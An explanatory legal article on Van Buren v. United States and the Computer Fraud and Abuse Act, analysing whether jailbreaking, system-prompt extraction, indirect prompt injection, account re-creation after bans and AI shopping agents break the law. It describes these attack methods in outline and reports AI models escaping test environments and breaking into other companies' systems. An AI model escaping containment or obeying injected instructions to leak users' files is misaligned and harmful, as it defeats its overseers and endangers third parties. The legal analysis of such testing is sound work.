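# Van Buren v. United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the legal risk of testing AI systems without permission

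## What does the anti-hacking law forbid, and what did Van Buren change?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main US federal law against hacking. It makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime and lets victims sue. Congress passed a first version in 1984 and rewrote much of it in 1986. In *Van Buren v. United States*, decided on 3 June 2021, the Supreme Court examined the statute closely for the first time and narrowed one of its two central prohibitions.

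The case concerned a policeman and a license-plate database, but it matters to anyone who tests software that belongs to someone else. People who look for flaws in an AI system without the developer's permission usually do so on the developer's computers, and often breach the company's terms of service, the contract for users of its website or model. If breaching that contract counted as breaking into the computer, much of their work would be a federal crime. Before 2021, several federal appeals courts read the statute in a way that supported that conclusion.

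### What the statute covers

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with intruders in mind, though the word "hacking" doesn't appear in it. Berris (2023), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer for members of Congress, recounts the common story that the Act grew out of the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager stumbles into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The 1984 law covered only a few kinds of computers, chiefly government computers and those holding financial or national-security data. Later amendments greatly expanded its reach.

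Section 1030(a)(2), the provision prosecutors use most often, makes it a crime to get information from a "protected computer" through intentional access that is either "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access." Courts generally apply "without authorization," which Congress never defined, to outsiders who have no permission to enter the machine. Congress did define "exceeds authorized access" as entering a computer with permission and using that access to get or change information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter." Most disputes have been over that final phrase.

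Liability depends almost entirely on whether the access was authorized, because the other elements do little to narrow the offense. A protected computer includes any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which courts take to mean any computer on the internet, such as a phone, a smart refrigerator or a web server. The servers on which a company runs an AI model easily fit the definition. "Obtaining" information includes reading it on a screen. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended the unauthorized access, but not that the person planned to steal or defraud.

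A first offense under (a)(2) is a misdemeanor with a maximum of one year in prison. It becomes a felony with a maximum of five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or to further another crime or a tort, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. After an earlier conviction under the Act, the maximum is ten years. By default, an individual can be fined up to $100,000 for the misdemeanor and $250,000 for the felony, or twice the gain or loss if that is more.

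Under subsection (g), a private plaintiff can sue for compensation or an injunction only if the violation also involved one of five listed harms, and must sue within two years. Four of these harms seldom arise from a research project: interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to a government computer used for justice, defense or national security. The fifth is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. A company suing under (a)(2) on this basis must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, did so without authorization or in excess of it, obtained information, and caused that much loss. It can recover only economic damages.

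### Sudoku, dating profiles and a split among the courts

Suppose an employee has a password for the customer database and instructions to use it only for company business, but she looks up a neighbor. By 2019 the federal appeals courts had split four to three on whether someone like her has obtained information that she was "not entitled so to obtain". The First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits treated a forbidden purpose as enough, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth required that the information itself be off limits.

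The leading Eleventh Circuit case, *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010), involved a Social Security Administration employee who looked up former girlfriends and women he hoped to date, then sent them flowers or turned up at their homes. The court upheld his conviction because he had looked them up for a nonbusiness reason, an understandable result given his conduct.

The best-known answer came from an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Nosal*, known as *Nosal I*. David Nosal had left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to download names and contact details from its confidential database so that he could start a rival business. They used their own logins, but company policy forbade disclosing the data. Kozinski (2012), writing for nine of the judges, held that the colleagues had not exceeded authorized access, because they had permission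 to see the data they took.

Kozinski based his reasoning on how the government's reading would affect people other than Nosal. Prosecutors had charged Nosal under a subsection that requires intent to defraud, but the phrase "exceeds authorized access" also appears in (a)(2), which does not, and Congress gave it a single definition for the whole Act. If breaking Korn/Ferry's policy exceeded authorized access, so did doing sudoku on an office computer, or falsely calling oneself "tall, dark and handsome" on a dating site that forbids false information. Until shortly before the decision, Google's terms had barred minors from using its services. Website owners could also change their terms without notice, so lawful conduct might become criminal overnight without a vote in Congress. Kozinski applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's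 favor.

The government said it would not prosecute trivial violations, but Kozinski replied that "we shouldn't have to live at the mercy of our local prosecutor." He noted that the Justice Department had already prosecuted a mother who posed as a teenage boy on MySpace, on the theory that lying about her identity broke the site's terms. Judge Barry Silverman dissented. He thought these concerns were irrelevant because Nosal's associates had stolen valuable data, knowing they had no right to it, and the court could consider the case of an employee who played sudoku if one was ever charged.

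### The sergeant and the license plate

Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Cumming, Georgia. His lawyers, Durrett, Shepard and colleagues (2019), gave the Supreme Court this account in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. In 2015, Van Buren was short of money and asked a local man, Andrew Albo, for a loan. Albo secretly recorded him and took the recordings to the sheriff's office. The case reached the FBI, which devised a sting. On its instructions, Albo asked Van Buren to look up the license plate of a dancer at a strip club, supposedly to find out whether she was an undercover officer. Albo gave him $5,000 and, some days later, another $1,000 with a plate number that the FBI had invented. Van Buren ran the number through a state database that he was allowed to use for law-enforcement purposes, then texted Albo that he had information. The FBI came to his home the next day.

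A jury convicted Van Buren of felony computer fraud, and the trial judge sentenced him to eighteen months. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed the conviction because *Rodriguez* bound it, as the court acknowledged in *United States v. Van Buren* (2021) when the case came back to it. This charge would have failed in New York, where the Second Circuit had held in 2015 that a city police officer who searched a federal crime database for personal acquaintances, against department rules, had not exceeded authorized access.

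The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote the majority opinion.

### Barrett's reading, step by step

Both sides agreed that Van Buren had accessed a computer with authorization and had obtained information from it. They disputed whether he was "entitled so to obtain" it, and Barrett began her analysis of that phrase with the word "so."

The Department of Justice (2020) argued in its brief that the definition "unambiguously covers" a search of a restricted police database for personal profit. It read "so" to mean "in that particular manner or circumstance," and argued that Van Buren had no right to the record when he was being paid to get it. Barrett objected that "so" refers back to something the text has already stated. The definition mentions no purposes or circumstances before that word, only the use of a computer that one has authorization to access.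 The question is therefore whether the person had a right to get this information through that computer. The government's reading would have allowed limits from any source, including a private contract.

The government argued that this reading made the word "so" superfluous. Justice Barrett responded with an example in which an employee who has no access to Folder X takes a personnel file from it, then argues that he was entitled to the information because human resources would have given him a paper copy. The word "so" rules out that defense, since only a right to get the file by computer counts. If the file is in Folder Y, which he may open, taking it does not violate the Act, whatever his purpose.

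Barrett then considered how the two prohibitions fit together. "Without authorization" protects computers from outsiders who have no permission to enter, while "exceeds authorized access" protects parts of a computer from insiders who have permission to enter the rest. She described both as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry," in which a person either can or cannot access the system, and either can or cannot access a given area within it. The government accepted such a test for outsiders but wanted motive to count for insiders, and Barrett saw no reason why Congress would have made purpose matter under only one of the two clauses. The drafting history supported her reading, because the 1984 law had expressly covered a person who used authorized access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend," and Congress removed those words in 1986.

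Justice Barrett turned to ordinary users only after that. She wrote that the government's reading would attach criminal penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity." If every breach of a computer-use policy is a crime, she wrote, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals." Her examples, sending a personal email from a work computer and using a pseudonym on Facebook, resemble Kozinski's. She also made a less familiar argument, that the government's reading would make criminal liability arbitrary. One police department might forbid officers to search a database for private ends, while another might forbid them to use what they find there for private ends. Both rules target the same misconduct, but on the government's theory only an officer who broke the first would be a federal criminal.

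Barrett did not need the rule of lenity, which Kozinski had relied on in *Nosal I*, because she thought the statute's text and structure settled the matter. That makes her holding stronger than his, but it also depends heavily on the word "so", which Kozinski had been willing to treat as mere emphasis.

### Thomas in dissent

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, thought the majority should have focused on the word "entitled." Being entitled to something means having a right to it, and that right ordinarily depends on the circumstances. An employee who may pull the fire alarm when there is a fire is not entitled to pull it to get out of a meeting, and a valet may not take a car for a joyride just because he may park it. Property law has long treated people as trespassers if they have permission to enter land for one purpose but use the entry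 for another. Thomas reasoned that Van Buren could look up plates for police work but was not, in ordinary English, entitled to look one up for cash.

Thomas was also not much troubled that the law could make criminals of ordinary computer users. He noted that federal law already criminalizes many common acts and that this offense is a misdemeanor without aggravating factors. He compared the penalty to the one for removing a grain of sand from the National Mall. He also did not accept that Congress had meant its 1986 rewording to exempt people like Van Buren.

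Thomas probably has the more natural reading of Van Buren's own case, since most people would say that a police officer who sells database searches has exceeded his authority. But the same definition applies to everyone, so whatever "entitled" means for him, it also means for a user who skipped the terms of service. Thomas says little about that user beyond noting that the penalty is mild. Barrett also pressed the government on this point. The government suggested that the words "authorization" and "use" might restrict prosecutions, but it would not commit to any particular limit.

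### What security researchers asked for, and got

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had also backed Nosal in the Ninth Circuit, filed briefs urging the Court to take Van Buren's case and then supporting him on the merits. EFF argues on its *Van Buren v. United States* page that treating a breach of a website's terms as criminal would let businesses choose who can be jailed. It filed its merits brief on behalf of computer security researchers and organizations that employ and support them. Researchers often have to violate terms of service to find vulnerabilities, because they are looking for the same flaws a criminal would use. Naomi Gilens, a legal fellow at EFF, said that Congress had meant to outlaw malicious break-ins, not to give companies "the power to shut down valuable research."

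EFF concluded in *Van Buren is a victory against overbroad interpretations of the CFAA* (2021) that the Act does not criminally enforce a private party's limits on how people use information or why they access it. On that reading, a researcher who can view housing ads as an ordinary user may collect them for a study of discrimination, even if the terms forbid it. EFF also called the ruling "really good news" for port scanning, which means checking a computer from outside to see which of its network services respond. EFF noted that the Court had drawn on policy concerns from the friend-of-the-court briefs, including EFF's.

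That reading follows directly from the holding when a company's terms limit the purposes for which a person may use its system. It is less certain when the terms bar a person from access altogether.

### Footnote 8

A password prompt can be a gate, but Barrett left open whether a contract term can be one too. In the opinion's eighth footnote, she wrote that the Court "need not address" whether the inquiry considers only technological, or "code-based," limits or also "limits contained in contracts or policies." Orin Kerr, a Berkeley law professor whose work she cited five times, had urged a test based on technological barriers. He told the ABA Journal, in *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, that the opinion "doesn't answer everything" but "answers a lot."

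The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a briefing for lawmakers, sets out three ways to read the footnote. Under the broadest, a written rule can close a gate if it limits what a person may access, but not if it only limits why. An employee who plays solitaire despite a rule that work computers are for business would commit no crime. If the rule instead bars everyone from the games folder, playing solitaire might be an offense, even if the folder has no password. That would bring back much of the absurdity Barrett had just condemned, and the briefing points out that this reading is hard to square with other passages in her opinion, which speak of trespassing into computer systems. A narrower reading keeps the test mostly technological and uses written rules to interpret the barrier. For example, a password means less if the owner hands it out and has a policy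 of letting people use it. Under the third reading, the Court may only have been leaving room for older rulings that a company can revoke a particular person's permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter.

Trial courts have since reached different conclusions, as Berris records. A federal court in Utah rejected the view that cracking a password is the only way to access a computer without authorization. It held that a jury could find a man liable for guessing the addresses of unprotected pages, because the contents were so sensitive that he believed the owner had meant to lock them. Another Utah ruling, unpublished, found that a person can lack authorization after breaching terms of service and ignoring several cease-and-desist letters. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result for public web pages, which in its view have no barrier to access.

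### Does "loss" mean broken computers?

Barrett's opinion also discusses two definitions that matter to anyone facing a civil suit under the Act. "Damage" means impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and "loss" means a victim's reasonable costs, including those of responding to an offense and restoring data. Barrett read both as focused on "technological harms," such as corrupted files, and found them a poor fit for the misuse of information by someone with access to it. Van Buren's search had not harmed the database. Barrett used the definitions as evidence of what "exceeds authorized access" means. Nobody had sued Van Buren for money, so her remark is not a holding about what a civil plaintiff must prove.

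Defendants still cite it, because it could keep a company from meeting the $5,000 threshold if its only expense was finding out what had happened. The argument succeeded in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024). X, formerly Twitter, had sued a research group over access to its data, and Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco dismissed the CFAA claim because the cost of X's internal investigation was not a technological harm. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's earlier decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which counted the hours Facebook's staff had spent analyzing and responding to unwanted access, and which *Van Buren* did not overrule. The statutory text supports Facebook's side, because Congress listed "conducting a damage assessment" among the costs that count, and a company has to pay for the assessment whether or not it finds any damage.

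## Is it a crime to jailbreak or red-team an AI model against its terms of service?

Jailbreaking means wording prompts so that an AI model produces output its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. It is a common method in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws before others exploit them. Someone who jailbreaks a commercial model from their own account, without the developer's permission, almost certainly breaches a contract. After *Van Buren* they probably don't commit a federal crime, but the risk grows as a test gets closer to other people's information or computers.

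### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" or to try to discover the "underlying components" of its models. The terms also ban extracting output automatically, so a tester who sends thousands of prompts by script breaches them even if every prompt is harmless.

Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 30 July, prohibit "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside the company's testing programs. Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that an AI system reads, to make the system act against its operator's or user's wishes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, bans both jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic." It also forbids banned users from returning through another account.

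The companies make exceptions, but they decide who gets them. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) says the company may make exceptions for scientific work, among other things. Anthropic has programs that let people apply for adjusted safeguards, for example in cybersecurity.

The companies also make their permission conditional. OpenAI lets people use its services subject to "your compliance with these Terms," and Google gives permission "if you agree to follow these terms." A prosecutor could argue that a user who jailbreaks the model loses permission to access the company's servers at all, and so accesses them "without authorization." The Supreme Court did not rule out that argument in *Van Buren*, because footnote 8 left open whether a contract can bar access to a computer. The year before *Van Buren*, a federal trial judge had rejected a very similar argument in a case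 about fictitious job seekers.

### The fake job seekers

Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether hiring websites rank candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs, and compare where the sites ranked each candidate. They named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as possible targets. They would label every profile and posting as fictitious and pay any fees. But the plan required false information or fake accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited.

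In 2016, before running the study, they and others sued the government, arguing that the CFAA violated their freedom of speech if it made the study a crime. The government replied that the plaintiffs faced no credible threat of prosecution. Yet the head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible."

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (earlier *Sandvig v. Sessions*), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in March 2020 that breaching a consumer website's terms of service does not violate the CFAA's access provision, so he did not reach the free-speech question. The government had argued that a homepage notice making further access conditional on even one term was a sufficient barrier. Bates thought that enforcing terms of service through criminal law would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature,"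 and that the terms are too long and too changeable to give fair warning of a crime.

In his view, a person accesses a computer without authorization only by bypassing an "authentication gate," such as a password prompt, which checks whether the user has a right to the information. Wilson and Mislove would log in with usernames and passwords they had created, so they would not bypass such a gate.

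The plan closely resembles much AI red teaming, in which outsiders break a company's terms to study its algorithm through ordinary accounts. But a federal trial judge's ruling doesn't bind any other court. Bates also dismissed the case as moot, so although he agreed with the researchers' reading of the statute, he issued no order barring a prosecution. He relied partly on the rule of lenity. The Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected his view of contracts.

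### Open weights on one's own machine

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. A tester who runs such a model on their own computer and bypasses its refusals doesn't enter anyone else's machine. The tester decides who may use that computer, so there is no access restriction to get past. The license may forbid this, but that is a matter for contract or copyright law.

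This is the safest of the cases because of where the testing happens, not because the model is open. Interfering with the copy that other people download is different. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes breaking through security barriers to tamper with a model before others use it as a classic case of hacking on any reading of the Act.

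### A jailbreak through one's own account

A tester who jailbreaks a hosted model is using a computer that belongs to the developer or its cloud provider, but the tester has an account that permits access. The terms of service restrict what the tester may do with that access. Under *Van Buren*, a bad or forbidden purpose does not make permitted access a crime.

A year before *Van Buren*, Siva Kumar and his co-authors, who include the security expert Bruce Schneier, considered a paying user who can only send queries to a model and read the answers. They analyzed eight kinds of attack under the two readings of "exceeds authorized access" that divided the appeals courts. On the narrow reading, which required the user to get around a technical barrier, only tampering with the supply chain and exploiting ordinary software bugs violated section 1030(a)(2). On the broad reading, under which breaking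 the terms could be enough, only one attack was clearly not a violation. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and it did, at least for limits on the purpose of access.

Evasion, which means altering an input to get the answer one wants, was the attack that Siva Kumar and colleagues considered safe on both readings. In one example, researchers attached harmless code from an online gaming repository to ransomware, and an antivirus product classified the result as benign. Of the eight attacks, evasion is the closest to a jailbreak. But the paper considered it safe on the broad reading only because its sample terms, based on Google's at the time, did not prohibit it. Google's current terms prohibit jailbreaking by name, so a tester now has to rely on *Van Buren*'s rejection of the broad reading.

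Section 1030(a)(5)(A) is a separate offense that applies whether or not the user had access. It covers anyone who knowingly sends a "program, information, code, or command" and by doing so intentionally causes damage without authorization. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that "reprogramming" a model, or making it do a task its creator never intended, would impair the system enough to count as damage. In their example, researchers made an image classifier count squares.

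If that is right, many jailbreaks could count as damage too. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their view that evasion causes no damage, since in both cases the attacker only sends queries and the model is unchanged for the next user. Their argument is stronger for poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its launch because users had taught it to post racist comments. A tester therefore has more reason to worry if the prompts might change the model or disrupt the service for other people.

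As of late 2024, no developer had sought money or an injunction to enforce its terms, although some had suspended accounts, according to Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). In their view, the CFAA offers developers "limited recourse." Their survey covered action by companies and did not cover action by prosecutors.

In February 2024, OpenAI nonetheless told a federal court in New York that *The New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 paper by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar written with security testing in mind, cites the episode as a warning that companies can portray careful prompting as an attack. But OpenAI made the accusation in a motion to dismiss the newspaper's copyright suit against it, so the court did not have to rule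 on whether the *Times* had violated the CFAA.

### Is a safety filter a gate?

The main argument for treating a jailbreak as a crime is that the developer put up a technical barrier and the user got around it. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) argues that an AI system contains code separating permitted from forbidden content, and that someone who knowingly bypasses that code accesses the computer without authorization. Newly generated text is still information obtained from a computer. The text of some prompts also shows intent. In one experiment, a model refused to write a post encouraging drunk driving until researchers added a string of letters and symbols designed to defeat the refusal.

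Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field, such as a search box, and gets records the site's owner meant to keep private. Law professor Orin Kerr regards SQL injection as illegal even though the field is open to the public.

The comparison with SQL injection works poorly for an ordinary jailbreak. SQL injection retrieves stored records that are off limits to the attacker, but when a model writes a forbidden recipe, there may be no stored recipe that the user was barred from opening. Kilovaty thinks this makes little difference, and he may be right about whether the user has "obtained" information. But an account holder already has permission to enter the system, so the more natural charge is exceeding authorized access. That charge requires "information in the computer" that is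 off limits to the user, and the examples in *Van Buren* are files, folders and databases. A refusal doesn't close off any such area, since the user is talking to the same model before and after it.

Bates's test also counts against Kilovaty's view. Quoting Kerr, Bates wrote that the key point is "not that some code was circumvented" but that the owner had made access depend on who the user was. A typical safety filter responds to what the user asks for, so it would block the same request from any other customer.

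Anthropic's verification programs weaken that reply in the areas they cover. If approved cybersecurity researchers get looser safeguards than everyone else, the filter depends partly on who is asking. Tricking the model into giving output reserved for verified users then looks a little more like bypassing a login.

Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a mere "speed bump," and Kilovaty acknowledges that it isn't clear how good a filter must be to count as a barrier. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers have found many ways around existing safeguards. Kilovaty suggests that liability may need to depend more on the user's state of mind and on how dangerous the output is. That may be a sensible basis for a new statute, but under section 1030(a)(2), if getting around a filter is unauthorized access, it is unauthorized whether the model produces malware or a rude poem.

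Albert and colleagues see more legal risk than this reasoning suggests. They conclude that "a reasonable case can be made" that prompt injection, which they define broadly enough to include jailbreaking, violates the Act even when it is good-faith security testing. They accept, though, that courts could read the law more narrowly. They also explore a free-speech defense, asking whether it matters if the prompt is written in plain English, in programming code or as art. A judge may find it harder to see an English sentence as a tool for breaking into a computer.

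### Extracting a hidden system prompt

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, that users don't see. Albert and colleagues explain that companies hide them for competitive reasons. A tester may want to read them to learn what the model is instructed to conceal or refuse. The tester accesses a computer run by the product's maker or the model's developer, and has permission to send it messages.

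The gate is harder to identify here. Unlike a forbidden recipe, the system prompt is an existing text that the company has chosen to withhold. It resembles a file in Barrett's off-limits Folder X, and the comparison with SQL injection is much stronger. But the only obstacle may be an instruction telling the model to keep the text secret. The tester doesn't bypass a password or impersonate anyone, and the model prints the text in the same window as every other answer.

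Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that copying a model through repeated queries, or inferring facts about its training data, did not violate the CFAA under the narrow reading, because the attacker only draws conclusions from ordinary answers. That defense is weaker for someone who obtains a hidden system prompt word for word. Albert and colleagues say that much will depend on how courts divide an AI system into "areas," and a system prompt is a good candidate for a separate area.

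The penalty is also uncertain, because it can depend on what the information is worth, and Kilovaty points out that it isn't clear how to value a manipulated model's output. A company could probably price a secret system prompt more easily than an answer its model should have refused to give.

### A new account after a ban

Suppose the developer notices the jailbreaks and closes the tester's account, and the tester signs up again with another email address. The company had already told this particular person to leave. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that someone can violate the Act by coming back after a company has explicitly revoked their permission. The ban is also evidence that the tester knew they no longer had permission, which makes it harder to claim a misunderstanding.

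*Sandvig* offers only limited help. Bates allowed invented accounts on sites that let anyone register, but none of those sites had sent the researchers a letter telling them to stay away. He expressly declined to decide what effect such a letter would have. He also left open whether passing a check with false or borrowed business details would be a crime. A tester who uses another person's identity to get past a verification step therefore faces more legal risk than one who picks a new username.

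The tester's best argument is that the sign-up page is still open to the public and doesn't check who is registering. It is also unclear whether an automated suspension notice revokes permission as clearly as a lawyer's letter does, or only closes one account. But *Van Buren* gives less protection here than in the earlier cases, because the dispute is about whether the tester may access the system at all, not how they use it once they have access.

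### Prompt injection that reaches someone else

The greatest legal risk comes from an attack that gets into another person's data or a connected computer. AI assistants increasingly read email, browse the web and run software on a user's behalf. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page or message for someone's assistant to read. The assistant might then send the attacker private files that the user had allowed it to open.

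The attacker never logs in to anything, and has no account with the victim and perhaps none with the AI company. The gate to the victim's files is down for the attacker but up for the assistant, which has permission to open them. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* therefore argues that a strict reading of *Van Buren* leaves a gap, because the attack can succeed "without any actor technically exceeding their authorized access."

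Relying on that gap would be unwise. A court could treat the assistant as the attacker's instrument, much as it would treat a database that obeys an injected command, and could ask whether the attacker had any right to the files. If the injected instructions delete data or disable a machine, prosecutors can charge the damage offense, which does not require proof of unauthorized access. A tester can avoid most of the risk by using their own web page as the source of the attack and their own mailbox as the target. The developer may still object to the use of its servers, but no one else's data is involved.

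A tester may also lose control of the AI system. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, taking roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. Anthropic then disclosed that several of its models had broken into three companies' systems after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet during testing.

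Ballard Spahr warns that a company could be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage, if it deliberately turns off a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks. But although the damage need only be reckless, the statute requires that someone "intentionally" accessed the computer without authorization. A company whose AI agents broke out of a test will argue that it never intended them to enter anyone's systems.

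## Is it a crime to scrape a website, or send an AI agent to it, against the owner's wishes?

Scraping means using software to collect data from websites. In California and the eight other western states of the Ninth Circuit, scraping pages that anyone can open probably doesn't violate the CFAA, even if the owner objects. Sending a program behind a login after the owner has said to stop can violate it. AI agents make the question harder because they involve a user who assigns the task, a company that supplies the software, and a website owner who may want neither of them there. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the user of one such agent, and probably not its maker, was entering the site.

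### What a login changes

Power Ventures let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In 2008 it offered rewards to users who recruited their friends, and it had invitations sent through Facebook for those who agreed. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Breaching Facebook's terms was not enough on its own to violate the Act, and until the letter arrived Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent covered what it did. After that, their consent was not enough, because the computers were Facebook's. The court compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box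 and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can throw him out and refuse to let him back in, even though he still has the key.

hiQ Labs got a letter too. It copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff were likely to leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ asked a court to prevent LinkedIn from blocking it. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019. The Supreme Court then told it to look again in light of *Van Buren*, and in 2022 it reached the same result. A page that is open to everyone has no gate to raise or lower, the court reasoned, so visiting it is hard to describe as access "without authorization." This was a preliminary ruling. hiQ had to raise serious questions about LinkedIn's reading of the Act, and the court never finally decided that the scraping was lawful.

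The two decisions are consistent because Facebook required a username and password and LinkedIn's public profiles did not. The owner of a password-protected site can withdraw permission to enter by sending a letter, but opening a public page requires no permission in the first place. A researcher who collects public profiles while logged out is in roughly hiQ's position. One who logs in to collect more, after the company has sent a letter telling them to stop, is much closer to Power's.

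hiQ lost in the end anyway. In November 2022 the trial judge, Edward Chen, held that LinkedIn's user agreement unambiguously prohibited the scraping, and the following month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) describes how it works. Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the Assistant follows them in the user's browser.

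Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after Comet launched that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*. An agent can identify itself through its user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to a website to describe itself. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the Assistant, so Amazon could not easily tell it from a human shopper or block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon blocked the Assistant once. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that ordinary browsers and privacy tools also routinely leave out identifying strings.

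Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's similar state law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had earlier called the case close, granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the lawsuit is pending. She found that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She also found that Amazon had spent well over the $5,000 needed to sue, partly on staff time to build tools to detect and block Comet. Cooley reports that her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete customer data that the agents had collected from them.

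The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands. The lawsuit has gone back to the trial court.

### The appeals court's reasoning

Chesney had focused on whether the user's permission or Amazon's counts. Judge Milan Smith, writing for all three judges on the appeals panel, instead asked who had accessed Amazon's computers, and left the permission question unanswered.

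The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and Smith took that word to mean a person. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." He cited a dictionary and a definition from the federal firearms laws. That definition includes companies, so his reading rules out the Assistant as the offender but not Perplexity.

To decide whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, Smith used *Van Buren*'s description of access as entering a computer system or a part of it. He relied on a friend-of-the-court brief from EFF, joined by Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI, Digital Medusa and the Alliance for Responsible Data Collection, which he quoted at length because it "articulates the nature of the system most clearly." According to the brief, the user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, and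 the Assistant analyzes what is on the screen. The Assistant may then pass information to Perplexity's servers, but those servers never contact Amazon's. Smith concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

The earlier cases didn't settle the matter. Perplexity relied on *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a California trial court held that BrandTotal had not accessed Facebook's computers by using a browser extension to record what Facebook had already sent to users who installed it. But Smith noted that the extension only recorded data, while the Assistant seems to do more.

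Smith also invoked the rule of lenity. Amazon's case was civil, but the same words in the CFAA define both the crime and the civil claim, so a court that reads "access" broadly for Amazon also broadens it for prosecutors. Smith thought that even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, it would stretch the law far beyond the hacking Congress meant to prevent.

Smith was particularly concerned about Comet's users. If Perplexity was accessing Amazon illegally, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. Smith doubted that Congress had intended this, and cited the warning in *Nosal I* against turning everyday computer use into a federal offense.

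California's law deserved more attention than it got. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone else's access, and a company whose servers tell an agent where to click could well be causing access. Smith accepted that the state law might define access more broadly, but said that it still applies to whoever accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was the user.

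### What Amazon got right

Amazon's best argument was about control, since a user may type one sentence and Perplexity's servers then work out how to carry it out. Perplexity itself said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper." Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, but Safari doesn't choose the product.

*Power Ventures* also helps Amazon. The Ninth Circuit held Power responsible even though its users had agreed to the invitations, just as Comet's users ask it to shop for them. Smith said that the cases differ "in several respects" but clearly explained only one, that the 2016 court had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook. He conceded that the court's description implied that it had. Facebook was blocking Power's own internet addresses, so Power's machines were presumably connecting to Facebook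 directly. Perplexity's machines never connected directly to Amazon, which seems a better way to distinguish the cases.

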